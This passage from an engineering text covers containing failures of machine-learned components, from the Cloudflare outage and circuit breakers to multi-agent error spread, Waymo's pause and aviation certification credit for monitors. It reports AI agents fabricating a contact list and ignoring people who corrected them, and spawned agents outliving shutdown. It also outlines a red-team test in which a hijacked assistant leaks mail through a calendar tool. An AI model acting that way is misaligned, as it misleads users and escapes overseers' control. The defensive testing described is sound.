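Engineers took about two hours to trace the failure to the feature file and almost another hour to replace it. Tracing it was slow partly because the network kept recovering. The permission change was reaching the database gradually, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on where it ran. Engineers first suspected an attack, which seemed more likely because Cloudflare's status page, which doesn't run on the company's own infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time.

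Several services that did not need bot scores also failed. Workers KV, which stores data, and Access, which checks logins to customers' applications, both relied on the proxy. Turnstile, Cloudflare's replacement for CAPTCHA puzzles, stopped loading. The dashboard's login page uses Turnstile, so most customers could not log in to change their settings. Debugging software also slowed responses because it used so much processor time adding information to every unhandled error.

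Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who ignored the score noticed nothing, but those who used it to block bots turned away many real visitors. For them, the older version had replaced an obvious failure with a wrong score that arrived on time.

*Code Orange* identifies two interfaces where a barrier would probably have kept the failure from affecting any customer. The module could have fallen back on a validated default when it couldn't read the new file, and the proxy could have let traffic through with a provisional classification when the module failed. The plan also cites the speed of distribution, because Cloudflare released new software in stages but sent configuration changes to the whole network within seconds. On 5 December, before the company had fixed this, another change sent this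 way disrupted 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

### Barriers between services

Engineers have several standard barriers against such failures, and they use them in systems without machine learning too.

| Barrier | Failure it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A caller waits indefinitely for a slow or silent service | Some answers that were merely slow get lost |
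| Separate resource pool | One service uses up the workers or memory that others need | Capacity sits idle in one pool while another is full |
| Circuit breaker | Callers keep calling a service that is failing | Some calls that would have succeeded get refused |
| Default answer | A missing answer stops the caller | Results are cruder, and protection may be weaker |
| Validation before use | A malformed model or data file gets into a running program | Outdated rules reject good files |
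| Gradual release | A bad version reaches everyone at once | Urgent updates take longer |
| Rollback | A bad version stays in use | Old versions have to be kept in working order |

An invented mail provider shows how the first three work. Its server has 200 workers, each of which handles one request at a time, and receives 200 requests a second. Forty of these need a score from a spam model. The other 160 only open or search old mail. The average number of workers waiting for the model, *N*, is the number of calls per second, *λ*, multiplied by the waiting time, *W*:

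N = λ · W

The model normally answers in 0.05 seconds, so at 40 calls per second, two workers are waiting at any moment. If the model hangs and the server waits 30 seconds before giving up on each call, the waiting calls would need 40 × 30 = 1,200 workers. The server would run out of workers after about five seconds, and from then on people couldn't open their old mail either.

With a time limit of 0.25 seconds, only ten workers would be waiting. Time limits are harder to set for language models because a long answer normally takes many times longer than a short one. A separate pool of workers helps even when the time limit is wrong. If calls to the spam model can occupy at most 20 of the 200 workers, the other 180 stay free however slowly the model responds.

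A circuit breaker is a small program that counts recent failures and stops calls to a failing service. For example, it might cut off a spam model when half of the last 100 calls have failed. Callers then get an immediate refusal instead of waiting. After a set time, such as 30 seconds, the breaker lets one trial call through, and if that succeeds, normal calls resume.

The pause also helps the failing service recover, because retries add to its load. If the mail server retries every failed call three times, 40 calls a second become 160. After the main repair at Cloudflare, retries and a backlog of logins overloaded the company's dashboard for most of an hour. Its first list of repairs included more global kill switches, which let staff turn off a feature by hand, much as a circuit breaker does automatically.

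All three barriers react to delays and error messages, so none would have caught the older proxy's zeros. A breaker can catch some wrong values if it also monitors the distribution of outputs. For *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues interviewed five experienced software architects, who often recommended this monitoring. For example, it could flag a system that normally approves half of all loan applications but suddenly approves every one. The method works for systematic errors but misses a single bad decision.

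### Default answers

When a circuit breaker refuses a call, the caller still needs an output to use. One of the architects had used a default output for a media site, where the front page shows the most popular items if the recommendation model gives no acceptable result. Myllyaho and colleagues think a fallback like this takes few enough resources that probably every system could have one.

Choosing the default is harder when the learned component protects something. Cloudflare reported in May 2026 that its services now use the last known working configuration where possible. If none is available, each service either "fails open", letting traffic through with reduced functionality, or "fails closed", blocking it. Bot Management now fails open. Cloudflare's Access service had failed closed during the outage, which kept legitimate users out but also prevented anyone from reaching a protected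 application without authentication.

Failing open goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults and gives bot operators a reason to try to crash the filter. Failing open is still better than being offline for most websites, but not for a login check.

Other services should also be able to tell a default value from a real one. The older proxy's default score of zero looked real, so customers' blocking rules acted on it. A separate value for "no score available" would have let each customer decide what to do with unscored traffic.

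### Validation, gradual release and rollback

Cloudflare had trusted the feature file because its own software produced it. The company now wants to check such files as strictly as user input, and a new engineering rule requires every service to confirm that its dependencies are in the expected state. A program can check a feature file's size, look for duplicates and compare the feature names with those the model was trained on. It can also test a new model by running it on a fixed set of examples and comparing its answers with the previous model's.

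A program that detects a bad file also needs an alternative, such as keeping the previous file. In the outage, the proxy detected that the file was too long, but this did not prevent the failure. Validation rules can cause failures too. The architects interviewed by Myllyaho and colleagues warned that strict input limits may rest on wrong assumptions and reject valid data after a change.

Gradual release catches some faults that validation misses. Cloudflare first gives new software to its own employees, then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. If measurements get worse at any stage, the system automatically restores the old version. By May 2026, a new tool called Snapstone had extended this process to configuration changes. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. A bad change to Workers, its service for running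 customers' code, should now affect only a small percentage of free customers before the system reverses it.

Each stage of a rollout has to cover everything the change affects. The permission change in November was gradual, but a single updated part of the database could produce a file that went to every machine within seconds.

Small stages also miss rare errors. Suppose a new spam model loses two legitimate messages in 10,000 instead of one. In a trial with 10,000 messages, the expected difference is one message, which random variation can easily mask, and the recipient may never report the missing message. Gradual release therefore protects much better against crashes than against a slightly worse model.

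Two of the architects favoured a version that continues indefinitely, called a multi-armed bandit. Several models share the incoming requests, and those that perform better gradually get more of them. A faulty new model starts with a small share and loses it. The method requires a quick measure of success, such as clicks on a recommendation. It suits a video site better than a medical device, because the device's first patients need the best available answer.

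Rollback works only if people or software can reach the controls. During the outage, Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from tools they needed, partly because some of those systems depended on the failing network. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 employees. Rollback also restores only the software, so if a faulty spam model has deleted messages, reinstalling the previous version won't recover them.

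### Consumers nobody recorded

Engineers notice a crash, but wrong values can spread for months through systems whose owners don't know that they depend on a model. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) calls such systems undeclared consumers. One team at Google might write a model's predictions to a log, and another team under deadline pressure might use them as a convenient input without telling anyone.

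Even an improvement to a model can break other services that use its output. Suppose a mail provider's spam scores are all somewhat too high, and another team suspends accounts whose messages average above 0.8. When engineers correct the scores, the same accounts average 0.6 and the suspensions stop. Both teams' tests pass because neither team tests how the suspension rule depends on the scores.

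Sculley and colleagues recommend restricting access to a model's output so that teams must register before reading it. They also suggest that consumers use a frozen version of a signal until they have tested the next one. This protects consumers from unexpected changes, but somebody has to maintain several versions, and consumers may keep using an outdated one. Undeclared consumers are still a problem. Washizaki and colleagues listed them as an anti-pattern in 2019, and *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists them as a form of debt.

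A model's mistakes can also end up in its own training data. If a spam filter hides a legitimate message, the recipient never sees it or corrects the label, so the next round of training may treat the message as confirmed spam. Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness or keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. The mail provider could deliver a small random sample of suspected spam and ask the recipients whether it is spam, though a few more unwanted messages would get through.

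Two models can form a feedback loop without exchanging any data. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies whose models both predict share prices. A bug in one model changes what that company buys, which moves the market that the other model learns from. Neither company can prevent this with access restrictions.

### Errors passed between agents

Teams of language-model agents create such dependencies while they work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. It asked a Claude model to look up the list, and Claude created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents then took the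 file as proof that the list was real and spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

Using models from different companies did not prevent this. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and what evidence it was based on, which would have exposed the empty file. They also recommend using fixed formats for messages between agents, checking the work at each handover, and comparing the final result with the user's original request. A format check would reject a contact list with no addresses, but it would accept a list of 93 invented addresses.

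Shared inputs seem to need the most protection. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) inserted factual errors into question-answering tasks for six kinds of agent team, using three open-weight models. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in input that all the agents shared, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. The largest model was the most accurate on clean input but lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared. This is a common-cause failure, so checking a document once before the agents read it is probably a better use of effort than checking each message afterwards.

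Yu and colleagues also tried to find the source of a fault. They disabled one agent's function and looked for the agent whose output had deteriorated more than its inputs could explain. This identified the right agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% when they looked for the largest change. Engineers could use such a method to decide which agent to repair or roll back.

One agent's error can grow if other agents keep repeating it. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a small mistake can become a false consensus in six common agent frameworks. In their model, this starts when agents adopt a claim from one another faster than they drop it. Adding a layer that tracked each claim's origin prevented the error from taking over in at least 89% of runs, without changing which agents communicated.

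*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives only qualified support for a central checker. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Relative to a single agent, it reports an error amplification factor of 17.2 for agents that worked separately and 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator. These factors come from records of the agents' work and are not error rates. They did not significantly predict performance once the analysis included efficiency and other differences between the teams. Central coordination used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance.

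### Reduced service

A system can often contain a fault by giving up one function and keeping the rest. During Cloudflare's outage, its email security service lost a source of data on senders' reputations. It detected spam less accurately but kept processing and delivering mail. The dashboard could not fall back in this way, because users needed Turnstile to log in and it was unavailable.

In November 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere but continued service on city streets. On 5 November, three of its driverless cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after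 ban in California*), and the wider pause followed. According to Waymo, the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo's pause on freeway rides left much of its business intact. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) notes that Waymo had offered them in only five of its 13 areas, although Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, pointed out that airport trips would suffer. The pause narrows the operating domain to slower roads, where a mistake usually does less damage. It doesn't repair the fault, which could still occur on city streets because they have construction zones too.

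Deciding when to restore full service is the harder part. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, partly because of construction zones. It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, four months before the new incidents. This time, the state requires Waymo to show that its corrections work before the ban ends. That condition is sensible for any reduced service, because a lack of incidents while a function is switched off is little evidence that it has been fixed.

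### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the simplest form of reduced service, but its safety depends on where and when it happens. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's cars repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco. A cyclist who was severely hurt there sued the company, alleging that one of its cars had pulled over in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane and a passenger had opened a door into her path. On a freeway, a stationary car is in the way of much faster traffic, so the car needs a backup controller that can take it to a safe place, not just brake.

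Stopping many machines at once can be dangerous even if each one stops correctly. If a bad map file halts 40 warehouse robots at once, some of them may block the aisles that people need in a fire. Releasing the map to a few robots first would limit this risk. So would a fallback that lets affected robots drive slowly to a parking bay with the laser scanner still in control.

Software agents can also do harm by stopping halfway. Suppose the email assistant moves a meeting by deleting the old calendar entry and then creating a new one. If a circuit breaker stops it between the two steps, the meeting is missing from the owner's calendar. If the assistant created the new entry first, the same interruption would leave a harmless duplicate. For longer tasks, Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints to which the system can return. They also warn that agents started by another agent may keep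 running after someone shuts that agent down, so a stop command has to reach all of them.

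## Testing containment and giving it credit in certification

Regulators and insurers give little weight to a laser scanner that can stop the warehouse robot until somebody shows that it works. Engineers take credit for an architecture when they require less evidence about one part because another, such as the scanner, protects against its failures. Safety standards allow this within limits, which are harder to stay within for learned components because much of the usual evidence about software doesn't exist for them.

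### Grades of rigour

Nobody can calculate how often undiscovered design faults in software will cause failures. Standards therefore require rigour in development, such as written requirements, reviews and tests. They define grades of rigour, called assurance levels, and require a higher level where a failure could do more harm.

Civil aviation has five assurance levels. The table shows the usual failure-rate targets for large aircraft at each level and the number of objectives software must meet under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software.

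| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 |

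The car standard ISO 26262 uses its letters the other way round, so D is the strictest level and A the least strict. QM ("quality management") is below A and means ordinary good practice is enough.

ISO 26262 lists 83 methods for developing and checking software, and Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the checking methods still apply when the software is learned. A perception network usually has no written specification, and nobody can interpret its implementation. Without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods still apply. Even with one, an implementation that nobody can interpret rules out about three quarters of the verification methods, though it hardly affects testing.

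Some methods still apply but give engineers no useful information. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give the example of test coverage, the share of a program that tests have exercised. Every input activates all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

### A strict level for the monitor, a lower one for the network

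A network is unlikely to reach the top assurance levels on its own evidence, so designers try to lower the level it needs. Fenn and colleagues start with a single-channel system, in which the complex part inherits every requirement on the function. If a wrong output could crash the aircraft, the network would have to meet level A. If a monitor can disconnect the complex part, a typical allocation is level A for the monitor and level C for the complex part. A backup controller also needs level A. The reduction is modest, because software at level C still has to meet 62 of the 71 objectives.

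ISO 26262 has a similar procedure called decomposition, which splits one safety requirement between two parts.

| Level of the original requirement | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

Each part must be able to satisfy the original requirement alone, and the engineers must show that the two parts are sufficiently independent. Where one part guards the other, the guard should get the higher level. A car maker could therefore assign ASIL D to a braking monitor and QM to the network, but in aviation the network would need at least design assurance level C.

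The credit applies only to the requirements that the containment mechanism can satisfy alone. Suppose a network controls both speed and steering, and a laser scanner can only apply the brakes. The scanner can satisfy "do not drive into a stationary obstacle" alone, so the network can drop to QM for that requirement. The network keeps its original integrity level for "do not swerve into oncoming traffic", which the scanner cannot satisfy by braking.

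Where designers draw the boundary also affects the credit. Fenn and colleagues describe a tempting shortcut, in which the monitor reads images cleaned up by the learned component's software. That software must then meet the monitor's assurance level, which raises the cost, or the monitor will depend on software less trustworthy than itself.

Another design in their paper, a collision-avoidance system for drones, earns no credit. It uses neural networks for most situations and a conventional lookup table for those in which the networks perform poorly. Only one channel handles any given input, so the table does not act as a backup, and nothing catches a wrong answer from the networks in the situations assigned to them. Fenn and colleagues conclude that every part has to meet the full level of the function. The design does save memory and power, which was the reason for using networks.

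### The conditions for credit in aviation

When the monitor and backup need level A, Fenn and colleagues find that current aviation practice sets these conditions:

- The learned part reaches at least level C, and the design takes credit for the reduction only once.
- The monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the learned part, under all operating conditions.
- No failure condition of the learned part can make the monitor fail.

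The rule that credit can be taken only once prevents designers from counting the same kind of argument at several levels of the design. Suppose an aircraft has a camera-based landing system and an independent radio-based system that catches the camera system's errors. If the designers have already used the radio system to lower the camera system from level A to level C, they can't also use a monitor inside the camera system to lower its network from level C to level E.

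Fenn and colleagues think that partitioning or other isolation could protect the monitor from the learned component. But in 2023 they knew of no agreed way to demonstrate the assurance of a learned component, which makes even level C uncertain. They also doubt that a monitor can detect every failure, because many detectors of unfamiliar input are themselves learned components, and nobody knew how to specify the familiar-looking inputs that the network unexpectedly gets wrong.

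That second doubt is serious, but how strong it is depends on what counts as a failure condition. In aviation the term refers to an effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and many internal errors can lead to the same effect. The robot's scanner only has to detect that something is in the way, whatever made the network command full speed towards a kneeling worker. For a network that reads road signs or recognises a runway, there may be no such simple way to measure the effect, and the condition then looks close to impossible to meet.

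### One miss in a million

The detection condition says "every", but a calculation shows how near to that a monitor must come. Suppose the learned part fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, the target is one accident in a billion hours, and every failure that the monitor misses causes an accident. If *p* is the probability of a miss, then

(1/1,000) · p ≤ 1/1,000,000,000

so *p* can be at most one in a million. Better training relaxes this figure in proportion.

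| The learned part fails dangerously once in | The monitor may miss at most |
|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1 failure in 10 million |
| 1,000 hours | 1 failure in 1 million |
| 100,000 hours | 1 failure in 10,000 |

The allowance has to cover every reason why protection might fail. These include obstacles the sensor can't see, a backup that reacts too late, and a monitor that has broken down without anyone noticing. If a monitor breaks down silently at a rate *λ* and someone tests it every *T* hours, the probability that it is dead at a random moment is about

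λT / 2

A monitor that fails once in a million hours and is tested every ten hours is out of action for five millionths of the time, which is five times the whole allowance. Even with hourly tests, failures would use up half the allowance. A trusted monitor therefore has to check itself often, and the machine has to stop when the check fails.

### Why a clean test record proves little

Suppose a monitor has caught all of *n* failures. If its true miss probability were *p*, it would produce such a clean record with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers who want 95% confidence need this probability to be 5% or less, which requires roughly

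n = 3/p

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses no more than one failure in a million, a test has to show it catching about three million failures in a row. If it misses one, the test has to include about 4.7 million failures.

At one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours, observing three million failures would take three billion hours, or 34 years with 10,000 robots running day and night. Testing the complete system against its target of one accident in a billion hours would take just as long, so splitting the system into a network and a monitor saves no testing time if the testers wait for failures to happen.

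The same formula puts some of the clean records from published experiments in proportion.

| Test | Misses | Highest miss rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Laser monitor in a driving simulator, after the learned driver ignored an obstacle | 0 of 10 | 26% |
| The DITTO scanner on malicious model files | 0 of 92 | 3.2% |
| CaMeL against prompt injection in the *SecureClaw* test | 0 of 629 | 0.5% |
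| Needed for the example above | 0 of 3 million | 0.0001% |

All three experiments are useful evidence that the mechanism works, but none was designed to measure a miss rate. A monitor that misses one obstacle in four could still trigger ten emergency stops out of ten. The bounds also hold only for failures like those in the test.

Testers can collect failures faster by causing them on purpose. At one simulated failure a second, three million take 35 days. But the simulated failures may not resemble real ones. Suppose one real failure in 100,000 is of a kind that the simulator never produces and the monitor always misses. The true miss rate is then at least ten times the allowed rate, but these misses would never appear in the tests, however long the simulator ran.

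A figure such as one in a million for a monitor therefore rests mostly on a mixture of arguments. Engineers can prove that a simple monitor works under stated conditions, such as an obstacle of a certain height within a certain range. They can calculate how often its hardware fails and test for mistakes in the assumptions. They rely on Level A rigour to cover the remaining design faults, but this is a judgement about good practice and gives no measured probability.

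Operating data can at least show how often the monitor intervenes. If it intervenes once in 100 hours when the designers assumed once in 1,000, the permitted miss rate falls to one in ten million, and the original argument no longer holds. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to set target values and thresholds in advance, record operating data, and check whether the design assumptions still hold.

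### Injecting faults

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see whether the rest of the system contains it. For the robot, testers could inject faults at four places.

| Place | What the testers inject | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A black, frozen or outdated picture | The monitor detects it, or the scanner keeps the robot clear of obstacles anyway |
| Weights | Flipped bits, or the weights of an older version | The robot keeps its distance whatever the network commands |
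| Timing | A result after 59, 61 or 75 ms, or no result | Control uses the command that arrives within the 60 ms slot and slows the robot in the other cases |
| Output | Constant full speed, random values, an old command repeated | The scanner stops the robot in time, and control rejects the expired command |

Most random bit flips do little to test containment. Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit number in which some bits set the scale and others the fine detail. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which hardly ever matters. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes the weight to 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can swamp the network's later calculations. Testers should therefore challenge the containment with flips that cause large changes like this, then use random flips to estimate how common serious errors would be.

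Attackers can also cause timing faults. EASA's concept paper warns of "sponge examples", inputs constructed to make a model compute for longer. A test with such inputs exercises the same protection as an artificial delay, but it also shows whether the monitor and the control software keep their processor time while the network is busy.

When a fault is injected matters as much as which fault it is. A command to accelerate is harmless in an empty aisle, but it is a proper test when the robot is moving at 4 m/s and an obstacle is 4.61 m away, the distance at which the monitor in the earlier braking calculation has to decide whether to brake. Testers should measure how far from the obstacle the robot stops, since stopping with 2 cm to spare on a dry floor suggests that it would collide on a wet floor.

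Every scenario also needs a run without the fault. The laser monitor with ten successful stops halted the car for harmless obstacles in the next lane too, but fault injection alone would have shown only the successful stops.

### Assuming that the component is hostile

Injected faults are still the testers' guesses about what a broken component might do. A harsher test skips the guessing and treats the component as fully under an attacker's control. For the email assistant, it could go like this:

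1. The testers replace the model with a program of their own that has the same privileges.
2. They list everything the program can reach, including files, tools, credentials, network addresses and other services on the same machine.
3. They try each item, and also try whatever the design documents describe as closed.
4. For every service the program can reach, they find out what that service can do in turn.
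5. They compare the worst result with the authority that the designers meant to grant.

Following the services one step further often reveals unexpected attack routes. Suppose the assistant's mail tool can only draft messages, but the assistant can create calendar entries freely. The calendar service emails an invitation, with its full text, to everyone named in an entry. A hijacked model can therefore send private mail to a stranger through the calendar. A component's internal attack surface is the set of interfaces through which, if compromised, it can attack other components in the same system. These interfaces seldom appear in a list of the component's own permissions.

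This test requires no estimate of how often the model fails or how easily someone can deceive it. Its result stays valid when the model changes, but testers have to repeat the test whenever someone adds a tool or expands an access token's permissions.

The list contains only routes that work as designed or that the testers happened to find open. Testers have to attack the barrier itself to find bugs in it. They can send malformed messages to the monitor, change a command between its check and its use, or look for a route that bypasses the policy check. OpenAI attacked its own training sandboxes in a test of this kind.

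A test without failures is even weaker evidence of containment when faults come from an attacker than when they are random. The 3/p rule assumes that future failures will come from the same mix as those in the test, but an attacker who finds one gap will use only that gap. Security testers therefore report which attacks they tried and how much effort they spent. EASA's concept paper treats security separately from failure rates. It requires applicants to identify security risks specific to machine learning and verify that their controls against those risks are effective.

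### What rules and guidance accept in late 2026

The most general guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It sorts uses of AI partly by their connection to a safety function. Its mildest category covers AI that is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour. An architecture that contains the learned part well enough could move it into that category. The report also describes supervision functions, switching to a backup and diverse redundancy. As a technical report, it contains no requirements. The follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

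ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, followed later in 2024. It does not replace ISO 26262, which, according to slides by the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs, addresses whether engineers have implemented the specified function correctly. A companion standard, ISO 21448, addresses whether that function is safe enough even when nothing malfunctions. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses whether the AI's decisions deserve trust. The slides quote its statement that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk with AI. It sets out principles from which each project must build its own safety argument, so a car maker that relies on a monitor must argue for it case by case.

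EASA has been more specific about credit. In its 2024 concept paper, the agency says it will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning constituents (the model together with the processing of its inputs and outputs) contain nothing at level A or B. It also rules out reducing the level of items inside a constituent. Together, these limits seem to allow a level A monitor outside the constituent and a level C network inside it, but no further reduction within the constituent.

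The paper does allow architecture to compensate for some missing evidence. Applicants who cannot fully explain a model or assure its training may add a monitor on its output and a traditional backup, both of which must meet independence requirements. They may not use these to make up for gaps in the safety assessment or in security.

EASA's rules are still changing. The agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act, and published a draft third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, including operations with no person present, and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the comment period on the 2025 proposal had ended in March and that the agency's responses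 were still pending. A second proposal would connect the general framework with existing aviation rules.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as classifying AI systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. The agency applies similar reasoning to AI tools that approved organisations use, which gives a simple form of credit for containment. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on the output unchecked.

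The aviation industry's own standard is late. The American body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), when the two bodies aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025). In late October 2026, the working group's page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

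Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for the hardest cases, levels A and B. That coverage would suit a network behind a level A monitor, provided that regulators accept the monitor. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft emphasises the development process too much and the evaluation of the finished model too little. The FAA wants applicants to measure properties of the deployed model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

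The FAA works from individual projects. An early example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA agreed on a way to show compliance, but held the network to level D even though it is only one part of a larger system.
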